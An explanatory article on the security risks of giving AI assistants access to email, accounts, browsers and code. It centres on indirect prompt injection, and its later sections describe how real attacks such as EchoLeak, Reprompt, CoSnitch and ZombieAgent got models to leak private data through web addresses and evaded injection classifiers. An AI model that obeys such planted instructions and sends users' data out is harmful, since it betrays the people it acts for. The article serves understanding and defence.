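# Risks of giving chatbots access to email, accounts and code

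## How a chatbot is connected to email, accounts and code

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and similar products run on large language models, which take in text and continue it one small piece at a time. On its own, a language model can only write, so it can explain how to file an invoice but cannot open a mailbox. A bad answer does harm only if a person acts on it.

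Since 2023, chatbot companies have connected their products to outside services. A user can now ask a chatbot to search their mail, book a table on a website or repair a program, and software around the model carries out the work. A chatbot with such connections is an assistant, and an assistant that takes several steps on its own is an agent. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent more formally as a system that perceives inputs from its environment, keeps track of what has happened over several turns, plans and executes sequences of actions, and changes its environment by calling tools or communicating with other agents. The tools it describes include web browsers, code interpreters, file systems and payment systems. With tools like these, a mistake in the model's output can send an email or delete a file before anyone has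 read the output.

### One request, step by step

The developer, which is the company or programmer that builds the assistant, sets it up before a user types a request such as "find the invoice in my inbox and add the due date to my calendar". The developer writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions about the assistant's role and limits, and supplies a list of tools. Each entry in the list gives the tool's name, a description in plain English and the details the tool needs. For example, an entry called `search_email` might have the description "searches the user's mailbox and returns matching messages" and require a search phrase.

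The application joins the system prompt, the tool list and the user's request into one sequence of text called the context, which is everything the model receives as input at one moment. Developers train models to write a structured request, called a tool call, instead of an answer when a tool would help. Here, the tool call would name `search_email` and give "invoice" as the search phrase. A tool call is only text, so nothing happens in the mailbox until another program acts on it.

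The application that runs the model is ordinary software. It recognises the tool call, checks that the tool exists and that the details have the right form, and in some products asks the user for approval. Then it sends the search to the mail service with a credential that proves the user has allowed it. The model doesn't need to see the credential. The mail service returns a list of messages with their senders, subjects and dates. The application adds this list to the end of the context and runs the model again on the whole text.

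On the second run, the model calls a tool to open the message that looks like the invoice, and the body of that message is also added to the context. On the third run, the model picks out the due date and writes a call to the calendar tool. The calendar service creates the event and returns a confirmation. On the fourth run, the model writes a sentence for the user and makes no tool call, so the loop ends. One fourteen-word instruction has led to three tool calls and four runs of the model. A long programming task can repeat this loop hundreds of times.

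*Control at Stake* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes the same structure in email agents. It uses the term "intermediate data" for material such as the text of a retrieved email, which is combined with the system prompt and the user's prompt to form the complete prompt that goes to the model. Developers mark where each part came from, and model makers train their models to take those marks into account. But the models learn this only as a tendency, so a sentence in an invoice that reads like an order can still sway the output. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this weakness by planting such a sentence on purpose. If the assistant opens the invoice in its second step, the text is still in the context when the model writes a calendar entry in its third.

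### Connectors, access tokens and permissions

A connector is software that links an assistant to a mailbox, calendar or code repository. Developers often do not write their own. Wu and colleagues note that frameworks such as LangChain supply ready-made kits for services like Gmail.

To set up a connector, the user typically presses a button such as "Connect Gmail", which opens a Google page where they sign in and see the permissions the assistant requests. If they agree, Google issues an access token, a digital key that lets software use the account within those permissions and without the password. This procedure usually follows a standard called OAuth. Unlike a shared password, OAuth lets the user cancel one assistant's access without affecting anything else, and lets the service refuse any request that goes beyond the stated permissions. Access tokens often expire within hours, but the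 assistant's maker commonly also holds a second key that obtains new ones, so a connection can last for months after the user has stopped thinking about it.

The permissions are coarse. Gmail has one for reading all mail without changing it, one for sending mail without reading any, and one for managing drafts that also allows sending. None of them can limit an assistant to one sender's messages or one folder, so the invoice request requires access to the entire mailbox even though it needs only one message.

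Wu and colleagues reduce an email agent's actions to four operations: retrieving a message, searching, creating a draft and sending a draft. A cautious developer could offer the model just the first three, but that limit would exist only in the developer's own application. If the access token allows sending, the mail service will accept a request to send from any software that holds the token.

| Permission | What the assistant can do with it | What it leaves closed |
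|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Search and open any message, including old attachments, sign-in codes and password-reset links | Sending, deleting and changing messages |
| Send mail | Write to anyone from the user's own address | Reading the mailbox, if the user has granted sending alone |
| Edit the calendar | Create, change and delete events, and invite other people | The mailbox and other services |
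| Use a logged-in browser | Almost anything the user could do by hand on a site where they are signed in: read, post, buy, change settings | Sites where the user is signed out, and steps that demand a fresh password or code |
| Run commands | Read and change files, install and start programs, contact other computers | Whatever the operating system or a sandbox blocks |

The mailbox access in the first row can often give software what it needs to enter other accounts, because many services send login codes and password resets by email. An assistant with permission only to read can put private mail into its context but has no obvious way to pass it on, whereas one that can also send mail or load web pages has several. Products commonly combine such permissions. For instance, the agent Manus can read a user's Gmail and run code, as TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single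 email* describes.

### Browser agents and coding agents

Many websites offer no connector, but a browser agent can use them as a person would. The application gives the model a screenshot or text version of the page, and the model writes tool calls such as "click this button" or "type this into the search box". The browser carries out the action, the application captures the new state of the page, and the loop continues as in the invoice example.

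A browser agent works without a list of permissions. When a person signs in to a shop or a bank, the site leaves a small file in the browser, called a session cookie, and treats every request that carries the cookie as coming from that person. An agent in the same browser can do everything the session allows. The site doesn't offer an option to let the agent view orders but not place them, and it may have no reliable way to tell the agent's clicks from the user's. Some browser agents run on the maker's servers, in a fresh browser where the user has to sign in to each site on purpose. Others work in the user's everyday browser, which is more convenient but exposes all the sessions already open there.

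A coding agent reads, writes and runs software. Its most powerful tool is usually one that runs commands on the computer. This lets it do almost anything there, including search files, download a package or start another program. By default, commands run with the rights of the person who launched the agent. On a programmer's machine, those rights often include access to passwords and keys for company servers, stored in ordinary files.

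Developers can limit what a chatbot's code can reach by running it in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to files, credentials and the network. ChatGPT's first tool for running code, in 2023, worked in a sandbox on OpenAI's servers with no internet access. The agents that programmers now run on their own machines are more useful partly because they can reach the real project, its test systems and package libraries on the internet. A sandbox protects only what is kept outside it. If a user copies in a company server key that the agent needs, any code running in the sandbox can use that key.

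### The Model Context Protocol

In early products, developers built each connection separately. Connecting five assistants to twenty services would take up to a hundred connectors, one for every pair. In November 2024 the AI company Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for describing tools to an assistant and calling them. With a common standard, each assistant and each service needs one adapter, so five assistants and twenty services need twenty-five adapters. OpenAI and Google announced support in the spring of 2025, and MCP became the usual way to connect an assistant to new tools and services.

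The adapter on the service's side is an MCP server, which may run on the user's computer or elsewhere. When the assistant connects, it requests a list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, description and required details. The application adds these to the model's context. When the model writes a tool call, the application forwards it to the server, which does the work and returns the result. The invoice request would run as before, except that the mail server's developers would have written the description of `search_email`, and the assistant's developer might never have read it.

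MCP standardises the form of these messages but does not guarantee that a server is honest or competent. When a user adds a server from the internet, its maker can give the model text to read before any tool has run. Chu gives the example of a malicious server whose tool descriptions contain hidden instructions to pass on private data.

### Whose text reaches the model

By the end of the invoice request, four parties have contributed to the context. The developer wrote the system prompt, and the user wrote the fourteen-word request. The makers of the mail and calendar tools wrote the tool descriptions and determine how results and error messages read. Whoever sent the emails wrote the subjects and bodies the search returned.

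This last group has no relationship with the user. Anyone who knows an email address can put text in that mailbox, and Wu and colleagues assume that the attacker in their study can do only this. A browser agent takes in product reviews, advertisements and forum posts. A coding agent reads bug reports and the documentation of packages by unknown authors, and a calendar receives invitations from other people. Security researchers call all such material untrusted content, meaning anything in the context that someone other than the user or the developer could have written. Tool descriptions from an unfamiliar MCP server also count.

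A user's messages can include text written by others, such as pasted articles and forwarded emails. Some assistants also keep a memory, a store of notes that the application adds to later conversations. Chu describes how a document from a web search can corrupt that memory and influence an unrelated session weeks later, when the user would have little reason to connect the two.

### How access grew, 2023 to 2026

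OpenAI introduced plugins for ChatGPT in March 2023, with early partners including the travel company Expedia and the grocery service Instacart. That September, Google launched Bard Extensions, which let its chatbot Bard, since renamed Gemini, find and summarise material in the user's Gmail, Docs and Drive. Most of these early connections fetched information or started a task that the user finished on another site. OpenAI retired plugins in the spring of 2024 in favour of other ways to attach tools, and MCP came out that November.

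Browser and coding agents reached the market in 2025. In January, OpenAI released Operator, which worked in a browser on the company's servers. In February, Anthropic released Claude Code, a coding agent that runs in a programmer's own command window. OpenAI released Codex in the spring. In July, the search company Perplexity launched Comet, a browser with an assistant that can act inside the user's sessions. OpenAI released its own browser, Atlas, in October.

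The next step was an assistant that runs continuously. OpenClaw, an open-source program from November 2025, does this on the user's own machine, takes instructions through ordinary messaging apps and can start work on a schedule. According to Toyo Keizai's *シリコンバレーの話題の主役｢AIエージェントスタートアップ｣に立ちはだかる"門番"と"信頼"の壁*, OpenClaw attracted wide attention but was hard for non-technical people to set up and raised privacy and security worries. Later services are much easier to use, and investors have put $1.35 billion into one start-up in the field, Instinct. Meta has also released an agent, called Muse.

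In the invoice example, nothing happens until the user asks. An always-on assistant checks the mailbox every half hour, or runs whenever a message arrives, so it may read a stranger's email and act on it while its owner is asleep. Makers have also relaxed some of the limits on early products, as much for commercial reasons as for technical ones.

### How many people have granted access

According to TechRadar's account of Menlo Ventures' 2026 consumer report, 36% of consumers have given agents access to their email, 33% to web browsers, 31% to messaging apps, 29% to cloud storage, 27% to calendars, 23% to health apps and 20% to financial accounts. Menlo Ventures is a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic and other AI companies.

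TechRadar describes the respondents only as "consumers", so it is unclear which group its percentages cover. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a companion report on business spending, cites the consumer report's finding that four in ten AI users have tried agents. The consumer report's previous edition, *2025* (Carolan, Martin and colleagues, 2025), drew on a nationally representative survey of 5,031 US adults from April 2025, in which 61% had used AI in the past six months. Together, these figures suggest that roughly a quarter of US adults have tried an agent. The 36% who have let an agent into their email can hardly be a share of all adults, because that would be more people than have ever tried one. The figure most likely refers to people who have used agents, which would mean that about 9% of US adults have let an agent into their email and about 5% into a financial account. These estimates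 are rough because they combine surveys from two different years, and the share of adults who use AI has probably risen since the earlier one.

*40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* (Rijo, 2026) reports a similar result from a poll of 7,675 people for the communications firm Channel V Media. Only 8% of the US adults polled use agentic AI, and 18% call agents a good idea, which is hard to reconcile with the 40% in the headline who would let one act for them. Far more people seem willing to use an agent than actually do. The great majority of consumers still use free chatbots to search the web, according to Marketplace's *Is AI solving the right problems for consumers?* (2026). Privacy is part of the reason people hold back. National Law Review's *AI Agents Need More Than Curiosity* cites a Pew Research Center finding that 51% of Americans had avoided AI chatbots, with privacy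 a leading concern, and mentions other surveys in which people were reluctant to let agents read their email or move their money.

The number of potential users is growing quickly. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports that the share of US adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August, based on polling by the research group Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos. These figures cover all AI use, including plain conversation.

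Agents already generate most of the traffic among developers and businesses. Menlo Ventures finds that they account for 80% of all tokens, the small units of text in which providers measure use, on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to hundreds of models. Agents overtook human-driven use there in early February 2026. The 80% figure overstates agents' share of the work, because an agent's application may resend the whole context to the model at every turn of the loop. It also covers only one platform with a technical clientele. Spending is less likely to overstate the shift. Menlo Ventures estimates that companies now spend $34 billion on AI coding products, compared with $25 billion on chatbots, and that spending on the AI laboratories' own coding agents grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year.

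## Prompt injection through content the assistant reads

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone places text in a model's input to make it follow their instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, such as a customer who tries to get a shop's chatbot to ignore its refund rules. In indirect prompt injection, the user is honest, and the attacker's text is in something the assistant retrieves, such as an email, a web page or a tool's reply. *AgentVisor* (2026) makes the same distinction and assumes that the attacker can change only the text that reaches the assistant, not the model, the system prompt or the tools.

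Indirect prompt injection is the greater danger for an assistant that reads a mailbox. The user is the victim, and the attacker doesn't need an account with the assistant. A few attacks fall between direct and indirect injection, such as when a stranger hides instructions in text that the user copies from a website and pastes into the chat.

### How the attack got its name

On 11 September 2022 Riley Goodside posted prompts he had tried on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. In one, he asked for a French translation of a text that contained an instruction to ignore the request and write a taunt. GPT-3 wrote the taunt, even when Goodside added a warning that the text might contain tricks. Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble had reported the same weakness to OpenAI in May.

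The programmer Simon Willison popularized the name the next day. Willison (2022) pointed out in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* that developers were already building products by joining a fixed instruction to whatever text a user supplied, so the trick would work on them too. That week a recruitment company launched a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, and strangers soon got it to threaten to overthrow the president. In a second post, *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) wrote that he knew how to beat the classic attacks on websites but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection".

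In all these cases the person typing was the attacker. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) studied attacks by someone other than the user in *Not what you've signed up for*, which introduced the term indirect prompt injection. They tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which could read the page open in the user's browser, and found that text invisible to a human reader could steer it. An attacker can also leave instructions on a public page for a search to find, send them by email, or put them in shared code or an image. The planted text can be short, with an instruction to fetch a longer one. They also foresaw an email assistant that reads a planted message and sends copies to other people, as a computer worm does. Much of this was a forecast in early 2023, when few assistants could act on a mailbox, but by 2025 researchers had found a working email attack, EchoLeak, on Microsoft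 365 Copilot.

### A formal definition

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the attack in a way that fits the loop of tool calls described earlier. The model chooses each action from a context that holds the user's task, its own earlier actions and their results. The attacker alters one or more of those results, and the model chooses its next action from the altered context. The attack succeeds if the run as a whole passes a test for the attacker's task, such as whether a certain file has reached a certain address.

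This definition doesn't depend on how the planted text is worded. It counts only what the assistant does, so a model that reads the text, remarks on it and carries on with the invoice has resisted the attack. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader test, which counts an indirect injection whenever the run with the planted instruction differs from the run without it. Taken literally, this would include an assistant that noticed the text and stopped to warn the user. The test of He and colleagues is closer to what a user cares about, but someone has to specify the attacker's goal before applying it.

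### Jailbreaking, phishing and SQL injection

Jailbreaking means getting a model to break its maker's safety rules, usually to produce text it would normally refuse to write. Willison (2024) complained that people kept calling this "prompt injection". He reserves that term for attacks on applications that join trusted text with untrusted text, in definitions reproduced in *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*. The distinction matters because an injected instruction may ask for something no safety rule forbids, such as forwarding a message, which users request every day. However, Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* notes that two standard catalogues of AI attacks, from the organisations OWASP and MITRE, file jailbreaking under prompt injection. A product advertised as "prompt injection protection" may therefore have been built for either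 problem.

Phishing deceives a person into clicking, paying or revealing a password, whereas indirect prompt injection manipulates the software through text the user may never see. Teaching staff to recognise suspicious emails is little help if an assistant reads the mail first. An attacker who controls an assistant can also use it for phishing, by having it recommend a fraudulent site. Greshake and colleagues warned that people might trust such a recommendation more than a phishing email.

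Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack on programs that use the language SQL to query databases. A carelessly written program builds its query by pasting a visitor's text into a command, so a visitor who types SQL in place of a name can delete a table. The standard fix is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the command and the visitor's text separately and the database never runs the text as a command. In 2022, Willison hoped for a model with a similar separation, with one slot for instructions and another for data. By April 2023 he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with current designs.

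The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now warns against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by David C, its technical director for platforms research, argues that the comparison misleads developers into expecting a complete fix. A database handles commands and values by different procedures, so a fix can enforce the difference. A language model has one procedure, predicting the next token from all the text so far. Developers use filters, training and labels to try to add a distinction that the technology lacks.

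David C argues that developers should treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program that outsiders can always trick into using its authority for them. He says developers should limit the damage a confused model can do, and drop the product if they can't accept the remaining risk. He warns that prompt injection could follow the same course as SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, after many websites had adopted SQL without dealing with the problem. He bases his argument on how models work, not on attack statistics, and is more certain in some places than in others, writing both that a full fix may never come and that developers can only reduce the risk.

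### Can training make the model safe on its own?

The argument that it can't has four premises:

1. All text reaches the model as one sequence.
2. The model must take some guidance from the content it reads, or it is of little use.
3. Inside the model, no reliable mark shows which text has authority.
4. Attackers can rephrase their instructions without limit.

If all four premises hold, a developer can train a model against every known attack and still have no assurance that an attack with new wording will fail. There are serious objections to each premise.

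The context is one continuous text, and as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) points out, only markers separate its parts. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the word "send" gets the same numbers whether the developer or a stranger wrote it. Planted text also stays in the sequence, so the model reads it again at every later step. Wen and colleagues found that in four-round tasks, attacks on undefended agents succeeded 61% of the time when the planted text arrived in the first round, 15% in the second and 6% in the third. Part of that drop is unsurprising, since text that arrives late leaves few steps for the attack to succeed.

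The usual model design today does not keep instructions and data separate, but a different design could. Separate input fields are not enough. OpenAI had a model in 2022 that accepted the instruction and the data in two fields, and Willison noted that injections in the data field still worked. The separation would have to continue inside the model. In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) offer a mathematical proof that such separation is impossible, but they exempt models that process trusted and untrusted text separately or block one from influencing the other. They also point to ASIDE, a design that gives instructions and data different embeddings from the first layer. A fix may be slow to arrive, as it was for ordinary computers, which also keep programs and data in the same memory. Engineers needed about three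 decades to contain the attacks that resulted.

*RAISED* (2026) points out that tool results can contain legitimate directions, such as a sign-up page's request to enter a code the site has sent by email. An assistant trained never to obey anything in a tool result could not finish the sign-up. *RAISED* counts such blanket distrust as a failure. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), however, uses as its standard of comparison an agent that recognises no instructions in data and simply follows its plan.

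How much guidance a model needs from the content it reads depends on the job. A program that only copies due dates from invoices doesn't need to follow instructions in the invoices, and its developer can fix every step in advance. Wen and colleagues object that fixed plans make an agent too rigid for tasks where each step depends on the result of the last. This objection is strong for the general-purpose assistants that companies now sell, but weak for narrow tools.

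The best answer to the premise that models have no reliable mark of authority is role markers, special tokens that show where a user's message or a tool result begins. Pant and colleagues object that attackers can forge these markers, but a well-built application can prevent that by never letting outside text produce the real tokens. Developers can then train the model to rank its sources. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) gives the usual order, with system instructions first, the user's next and third-party content last.

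A model can receive the markers intact and still not treat the text according to them. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested this by examining models' internal activity. They wrapped copies of ordinary web passages in the markers for five different roles, then trained a simple classifier to identify the marker from the model's activity. Each passage had the same wording in every copy, so the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. They then wrapped real user messages in the marker for tool results. If the models relied on the markers, the classifier should have identified these messages as tool results. Instead, in four models, it gave the text a 76–88% probability of being the user's and at most a 20% probability of being a tool's.

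A second experiment linked this confusion to behaviour. Ye and colleagues hid the same command, to send out a private file, in web pages that an agent had to summarise, and varied the words around it. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent obeyed 2% of the time when the command registered least strongly as user text and 70% of the time when it registered most strongly. Simply stating that the text came from the user could be enough to make it register more strongly.

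This is the best evidence for the premise, because it shows why a model can still follow an injected instruction that is correctly labelled. However, Ye and colleagues tested models of 20 to 120 billion parameters and leave larger ones to future work. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that training models to rank instructions reduces the risk but does not remove it. Ye and colleagues think that much of the gain comes from models memorising familiar attacks, which would explain why new ones succeed.

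Pant and colleagues try to show that some confusion between trusted and untrusted text is unavoidable. Their argument uses the total variation distance (TV) between the internal states for the two kinds of text, which ranges from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap). If both kinds are equally common, even the best possible guess about where a text came from has an error rate of ½(1 − TV), which is 1% when TV is 0.98. The formula is correct, but it implies errors only if the states overlap. Raw embeddings certainly do, because the same word has the same numbers in both kinds of text. Later states also carry information from markers and surrounding text, and Pant and colleagues assume that these overlap too, which is the point in dispute.

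David C warns developers against blocklists because a filter that catches "ignore previous instructions" will miss countless other ways to say it. He and colleagues give an example that got past a detector called PromptArmor. It read like a company's routine procedure for new staff and contained no order to ignore anything, but one step sent the firm's internal messages to an outside address.

The best objection is that models generalise. They can recognise a request for a password in new wording, so a defence need not have seen every attack. Pant and colleagues prove that good behaviour on a finite set of examples can't guarantee good behaviour on an infinite set of rewordings. But the last step of their proof infers "fails" from "cannot guarantee", which doesn't follow. In their small test, two models refused all five attacks. The property they prove unattainable also requires the model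 to make the same decision about tools whenever two inputs mean the same thing. That is not quite safety from injection, because an assistant that obeyed every stranger's order, however it was phrased, would satisfy the requirement.

*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a certain kind of filter, which rewrites prompts before the model reads them, can't make every prompt safe. Each prompt has a danger score, and those below a threshold count as safe. The proof covers filters that leave safe prompts unchanged and treat similar prompts similarly. If a series of safe prompts comes closer and closer to the threshold, the filter leaves them all unchanged. It must then also leave the prompt exactly on the threshold unchanged, because otherwise it would treat that prompt differently from nearly identical ones, and a prompt on the threshold doesn't count as safe.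 To show that clearly dangerous prompts also survive, Bhatt and colleagues need a further assumption, that danger rises steeply near the threshold. The proof doesn't apply to a filter that blocks suspicious text, because such a filter treats some similar prompts very differently. Bhatt and colleagues say that it doesn't rule out better training, new architectures or checks outside the model either.

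The proofs thus establish less than their titles suggest, and only a weaker version of the argument is convincing. With present designs, nobody can certify that a model will resist every wording of an attack, and an attacker who can send many emails needs only one to work. A low failure rate may be tolerable for an assistant that can only summarise, but unacceptable for one that can also move money.

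### When content has a right to instruct

Even if a model could always identify who wrote each sentence, it would still have to work out which of those people may direct it, and on what matters. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) builds its definition of indirect prompt injection around this difficulty. Every such injection involves an instruction in outside content, but not every instruction in outside content is an injection, because the circumstances may authorise the assistant to follow it.

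A colleague might email the user to ask for the budget file. If the user asked the assistant for a summary of unread mail, it should report the request and send nothing. *On Task, Off Track* gives the rule that an instruction in content the assistant reads doesn't redefine the user's request or authorise additional actions. But if the user said "deal with routine requests from my team", sending the file in response to the same email may be exactly what the user asked for. The assistant also needs to know whether the colleague is allowed to see the budget and whether someone else has taken over their account, neither of which the email can prove.

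A README, the text file that introduces a software project, is a harder case. It usually gives a command for installing the project. A user who asks a coding agent to get the project working wants it to follow those directions, and an agent that refused would be no use. But following them lets a stranger choose a command that runs with the user's own permissions. A defence by He and colleagues does not try to stop the purest cases of this kind. If a user tells an agent to complete a to-do list that other people can edit, an attacker can add an item without disguising it.

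Such attacks are hard to spot from their wording. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger tested an early Anthropic demonstration in which Claude operated a computer. Willison reported that Rehberger used a web page that simply had text asking the computer to download a file labelled "Support Tool" and launch it. A real support page might ask a customer to do the same. This was an attack because the file was malicious and the user had not asked for such a tool.

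A prompt injection can be as short as one sentence on a web form. When a user asks an assistant to open an account, the site may ask for a code it has just emailed, and the assistant has to find the code in the user's mailbox and enter it. A dishonest site could show the same request just after triggering a login code from the user's bank. The request would look like part of the task, but the assistant would be giving the site the bank's code. The assistant could check that the sender matches the site, but honest companies sometimes send codes through other firms, so a strict check would also block some real sign-ups.

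For cases in between, He and colleagues suggest that the user sets a range of acceptable actions and the content may determine which of them the assistant takes. In their example, a user asks the assistant to check the language of a web page, then email Alice if it is English and Bob if it is not. The page's language may determine who gets the email, because the user asked for that. If the page's content leads the assistant to email Carol, the page has more control than the user allowed. This approach works well when the range is clear, but instructions such as "deal with routine requests" and "get this project working" leave the assistant to guess almost all of it.

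### New actions and altered data

He and colleagues divide attacks by whether they need a tool that the user's task does not. Wen and colleagues divide them similarly but let the two kinds overlap, since one planted text can do both. A third kind of attack changes only what the assistant tells the user. The invoice request from earlier can illustrate all three.

| What the attack changes | What happens in the invoice request | Does removing unneeded tools help? |
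|---|---|---|
| Adds an action | The assistant also forwards private messages to a stranger | Yes, if the assistant has no way to send |
| Alters the data in a requested action | The assistant creates the calendar entry, but puts the attacker's payment link in it | No, because the task needs the calendar |
| Alters only the answer | The assistant assures the user that a fake invoice is genuine | No, because the attack uses no tool |

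An injection that adds an action is easier to catch than one that alters data, because software can compare the tools used with the tools the task needs. When an injection alters data, the list of actions looks as the user would expect, so someone has to check the details of those actions. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) adds that an injection can also change how a model interprets earlier results, so that the error begins before the tool call that reveals it.

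Altered data also overlaps with ordinary fraud. An invoice with false bank details would fool a careful human too, and it needs no instruction to the assistant. It becomes prompt injection when it includes an instruction, such as one to replace the correct details the assistant already has on file.

An attack that changes only the assistant's answer can still lead to actions, because the user may act on that answer. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied sellers who plant instructions to the assistant in the text about their own product. The seller gains no permissions, learns nothing private and states no false facts. The instructions tell the assistant to favour the product, connect it with whatever it knows about the user's needs, and offer help with the next step. With GPT-5 as the assistant, the share of cases in which the user chose that product rose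 by an average of 77, 47 and 34 percentage points in three test environments. Six language models, including GPT-5, played the users, so these figures do not show how many real customers the planted text would sway. A defence that looks for forbidden actions can miss this attack, because every tool call can be legitimate and every statement true.

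## Reading email and leaking private data

An email account is an unusually good target for indirect prompt injection because strangers can send messages to it and most of its contents are private. Spam filters stop some of these messages, but they mainly look for fraud and malicious files, and an email with instructions for an assistant may contain neither.

A mailbox holds contracts, medical letters, years of conversation and password reset messages for other accounts. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, imagines an attacker sending the assistant instructions by email to forward the owner's password reset messages to the attacker and then delete them. If the assistant complied, the attacker could request a new password on another site and use the forwarded link, and the owner would find no sign of the reset in the inbox.

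An assistant also searches far more text than a person would read. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how this works in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Word and Microsoft's other office programs. When a user asks a question, Copilot searches their mailbox, stored files, chat history and the company's internal sites, and adds the relevant material to the model's context. The model may then read a paragraph from a stranger's email alongside one from a confidential contract.

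### The lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta" combines three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to send that data out. He argues that if an assistant has all three, an attacker can easily trick it into stealing its user's data. A tool that reads email provides the first two, and one that can also send email provides all three.

In principle, removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft. Without private data there is nothing to steal, without untrusted content the attacker can't give the chatbot instructions, and without a way to send data out, the data stays where it is. But it is hard to be sure that one of them has really been removed.

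Disconnecting the mailbox removes most of the private data, but the conversation itself may still be sensitive. In January 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed Reprompt, an attack on the consumer version of Copilot that needed no connectors. The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reports that the attacker could have Copilot reveal where the user lived, what holidays they had planned and which files they had opened that day. An email assistant needs access to email to be useful, so a developer can only reduce the data it can reach, for example by leaving out messages that contain login codes.

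Untrusted content is just as hard to remove. A developer could restrict the assistant to mail from the user's contacts, but colleagues forward messages from outsiders, and attackers sometimes take over a colleague's account. In the Reprompt attack, the attacker put instructions into a link to Copilot's genuine website, so the attack didn't depend on the contents of anyone's mailbox. When the user clicked the link, Copilot opened and ran the instructions as if the user had typed them. Copilot then fetched further instructions from the attacker's server, so nobody could tell from the original link what the attacker was after.

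Blocking communication with the outside looks like the most practical choice, since an assistant can search and summarise mail without being able to send any. Willison lists 17 attacks of this general kind on commercial products between April 2023 and June 2025, and writes that the makers promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the route the data had taken. But he calls the possible routes "almost limitless", because any tool that makes a web request can carry data. Closing one route also does not make the model harder to mislead. An assistant that cannot send anything out could still delete messages or give its user false answers.

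The three capabilities can come together across separate conversations. In August 2026 Varonis described CoSnitch, an attack that used Copilot's memory. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* explains that a malicious web page could add instructions to Copilot's permanent memory when the user asked Copilot to summarize the page. The instructions remained even if the user changed their password. Varonis warned that the danger increases once a user connects Gmail, Drive or Calendar. For example, a user could ask for a summary of the malicious page in March, when Copilot had no private mail to steal, and connect a mailbox in April, when the instructions would still be in memory.

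Willison advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid the trifecta entirely. For someone who wants a general email assistant, this nearly amounts to advice not to use one. Whether attacks work as "easily" as Willison says also depends on the product. Microsoft had put several obstacles in the way of each attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, and the researchers had to get around all of them.

### How a web address carries data

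Most of these attacks put the stolen data in a web address. When a browser loads a picture, it sends the picture's address to a server, which normally keeps a record of the request. If the attacker owns the server and the address ends in "847291", the attacker can read those six digits in the record, even if the server has no picture at that address.

An attacker can plant an instruction to include a picture in the answer, with private data at the end of the picture's address. The model only writes text, without making a tool call, and the user's browser then tries to load the picture automatically. A link can carry data in the same way, but the user has to click on it. According to SoylentNews' *SearchLeak exploit shows why the industry's approach to LLM security fails*, attackers turned to these methods because Copilot and most similar products prevent the model from sending emails or submitting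 web forms in ways that could leak data.

Developers have two common defences. The application can delete outside web addresses from the answer before displaying it, and it can use a content security policy, a standard web safeguard, to limit the sites from which the browser may load pictures.

A developer might also forbid the assistant to add anything to a web address it has been given. ZombieAgent, an attack on ChatGPT and its connected apps, would get around this rule. According to The Hacker News, the attacker supplies a list of complete addresses, one for each letter and digit and one for a space. ChatGPT opens them, without changing them, in the order that spells out the data. Sending a six-digit login code takes six requests.

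### EchoLeak

In January 2025 Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, reported a series of flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot that it named EchoLeak. It published the details on 11 June, after Microsoft had fixed the flaws. Fortune (2025) described EchoLeak as the first known zero-click attack on an AI agent. The victim didn't have to open the attacker's email, click on anything or approve an action. The attack worked only if the victim asked Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve the email.

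The attack began with an ordinary email from outside the company. Microsoft used classifiers, programs trained to recognise prompt injections, to keep malicious text away from the model. Aim's researchers got past them by writing the email as if its instructions were for the employee who received it, with no mention of Copilot or AI. Businesses constantly send each other instructions, and Ravia, who now heads the team, considers an email like this one inherently difficult, though not impossible, to detect.

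Next, Copilot had to retrieve the email. Search systems like Copilot's typically divide long documents into pieces and look for the pieces closest in meaning to the user's question. A short email about one subject would match few questions, so the researchers wrote a long one with many sections. Each section had a heading on a common staff topic, such as leave or the procedure for new employees, and repeated the same instructions. The researchers didn't know how Copilot's search worked internally, but questions on various topics brought up the email. Ravia doesn't report how often this happened.

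Once the email was in the context, its instructions directed the model to pick out the most sensitive information there and put it into a web address. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which text from an untrusted source gets the model to use trusted data without the user's consent. The attack also makes Copilot the kind of confused deputy that David C warns about, because the sender had no right to read the company's files but Copilot could read them on the employee's behalf.

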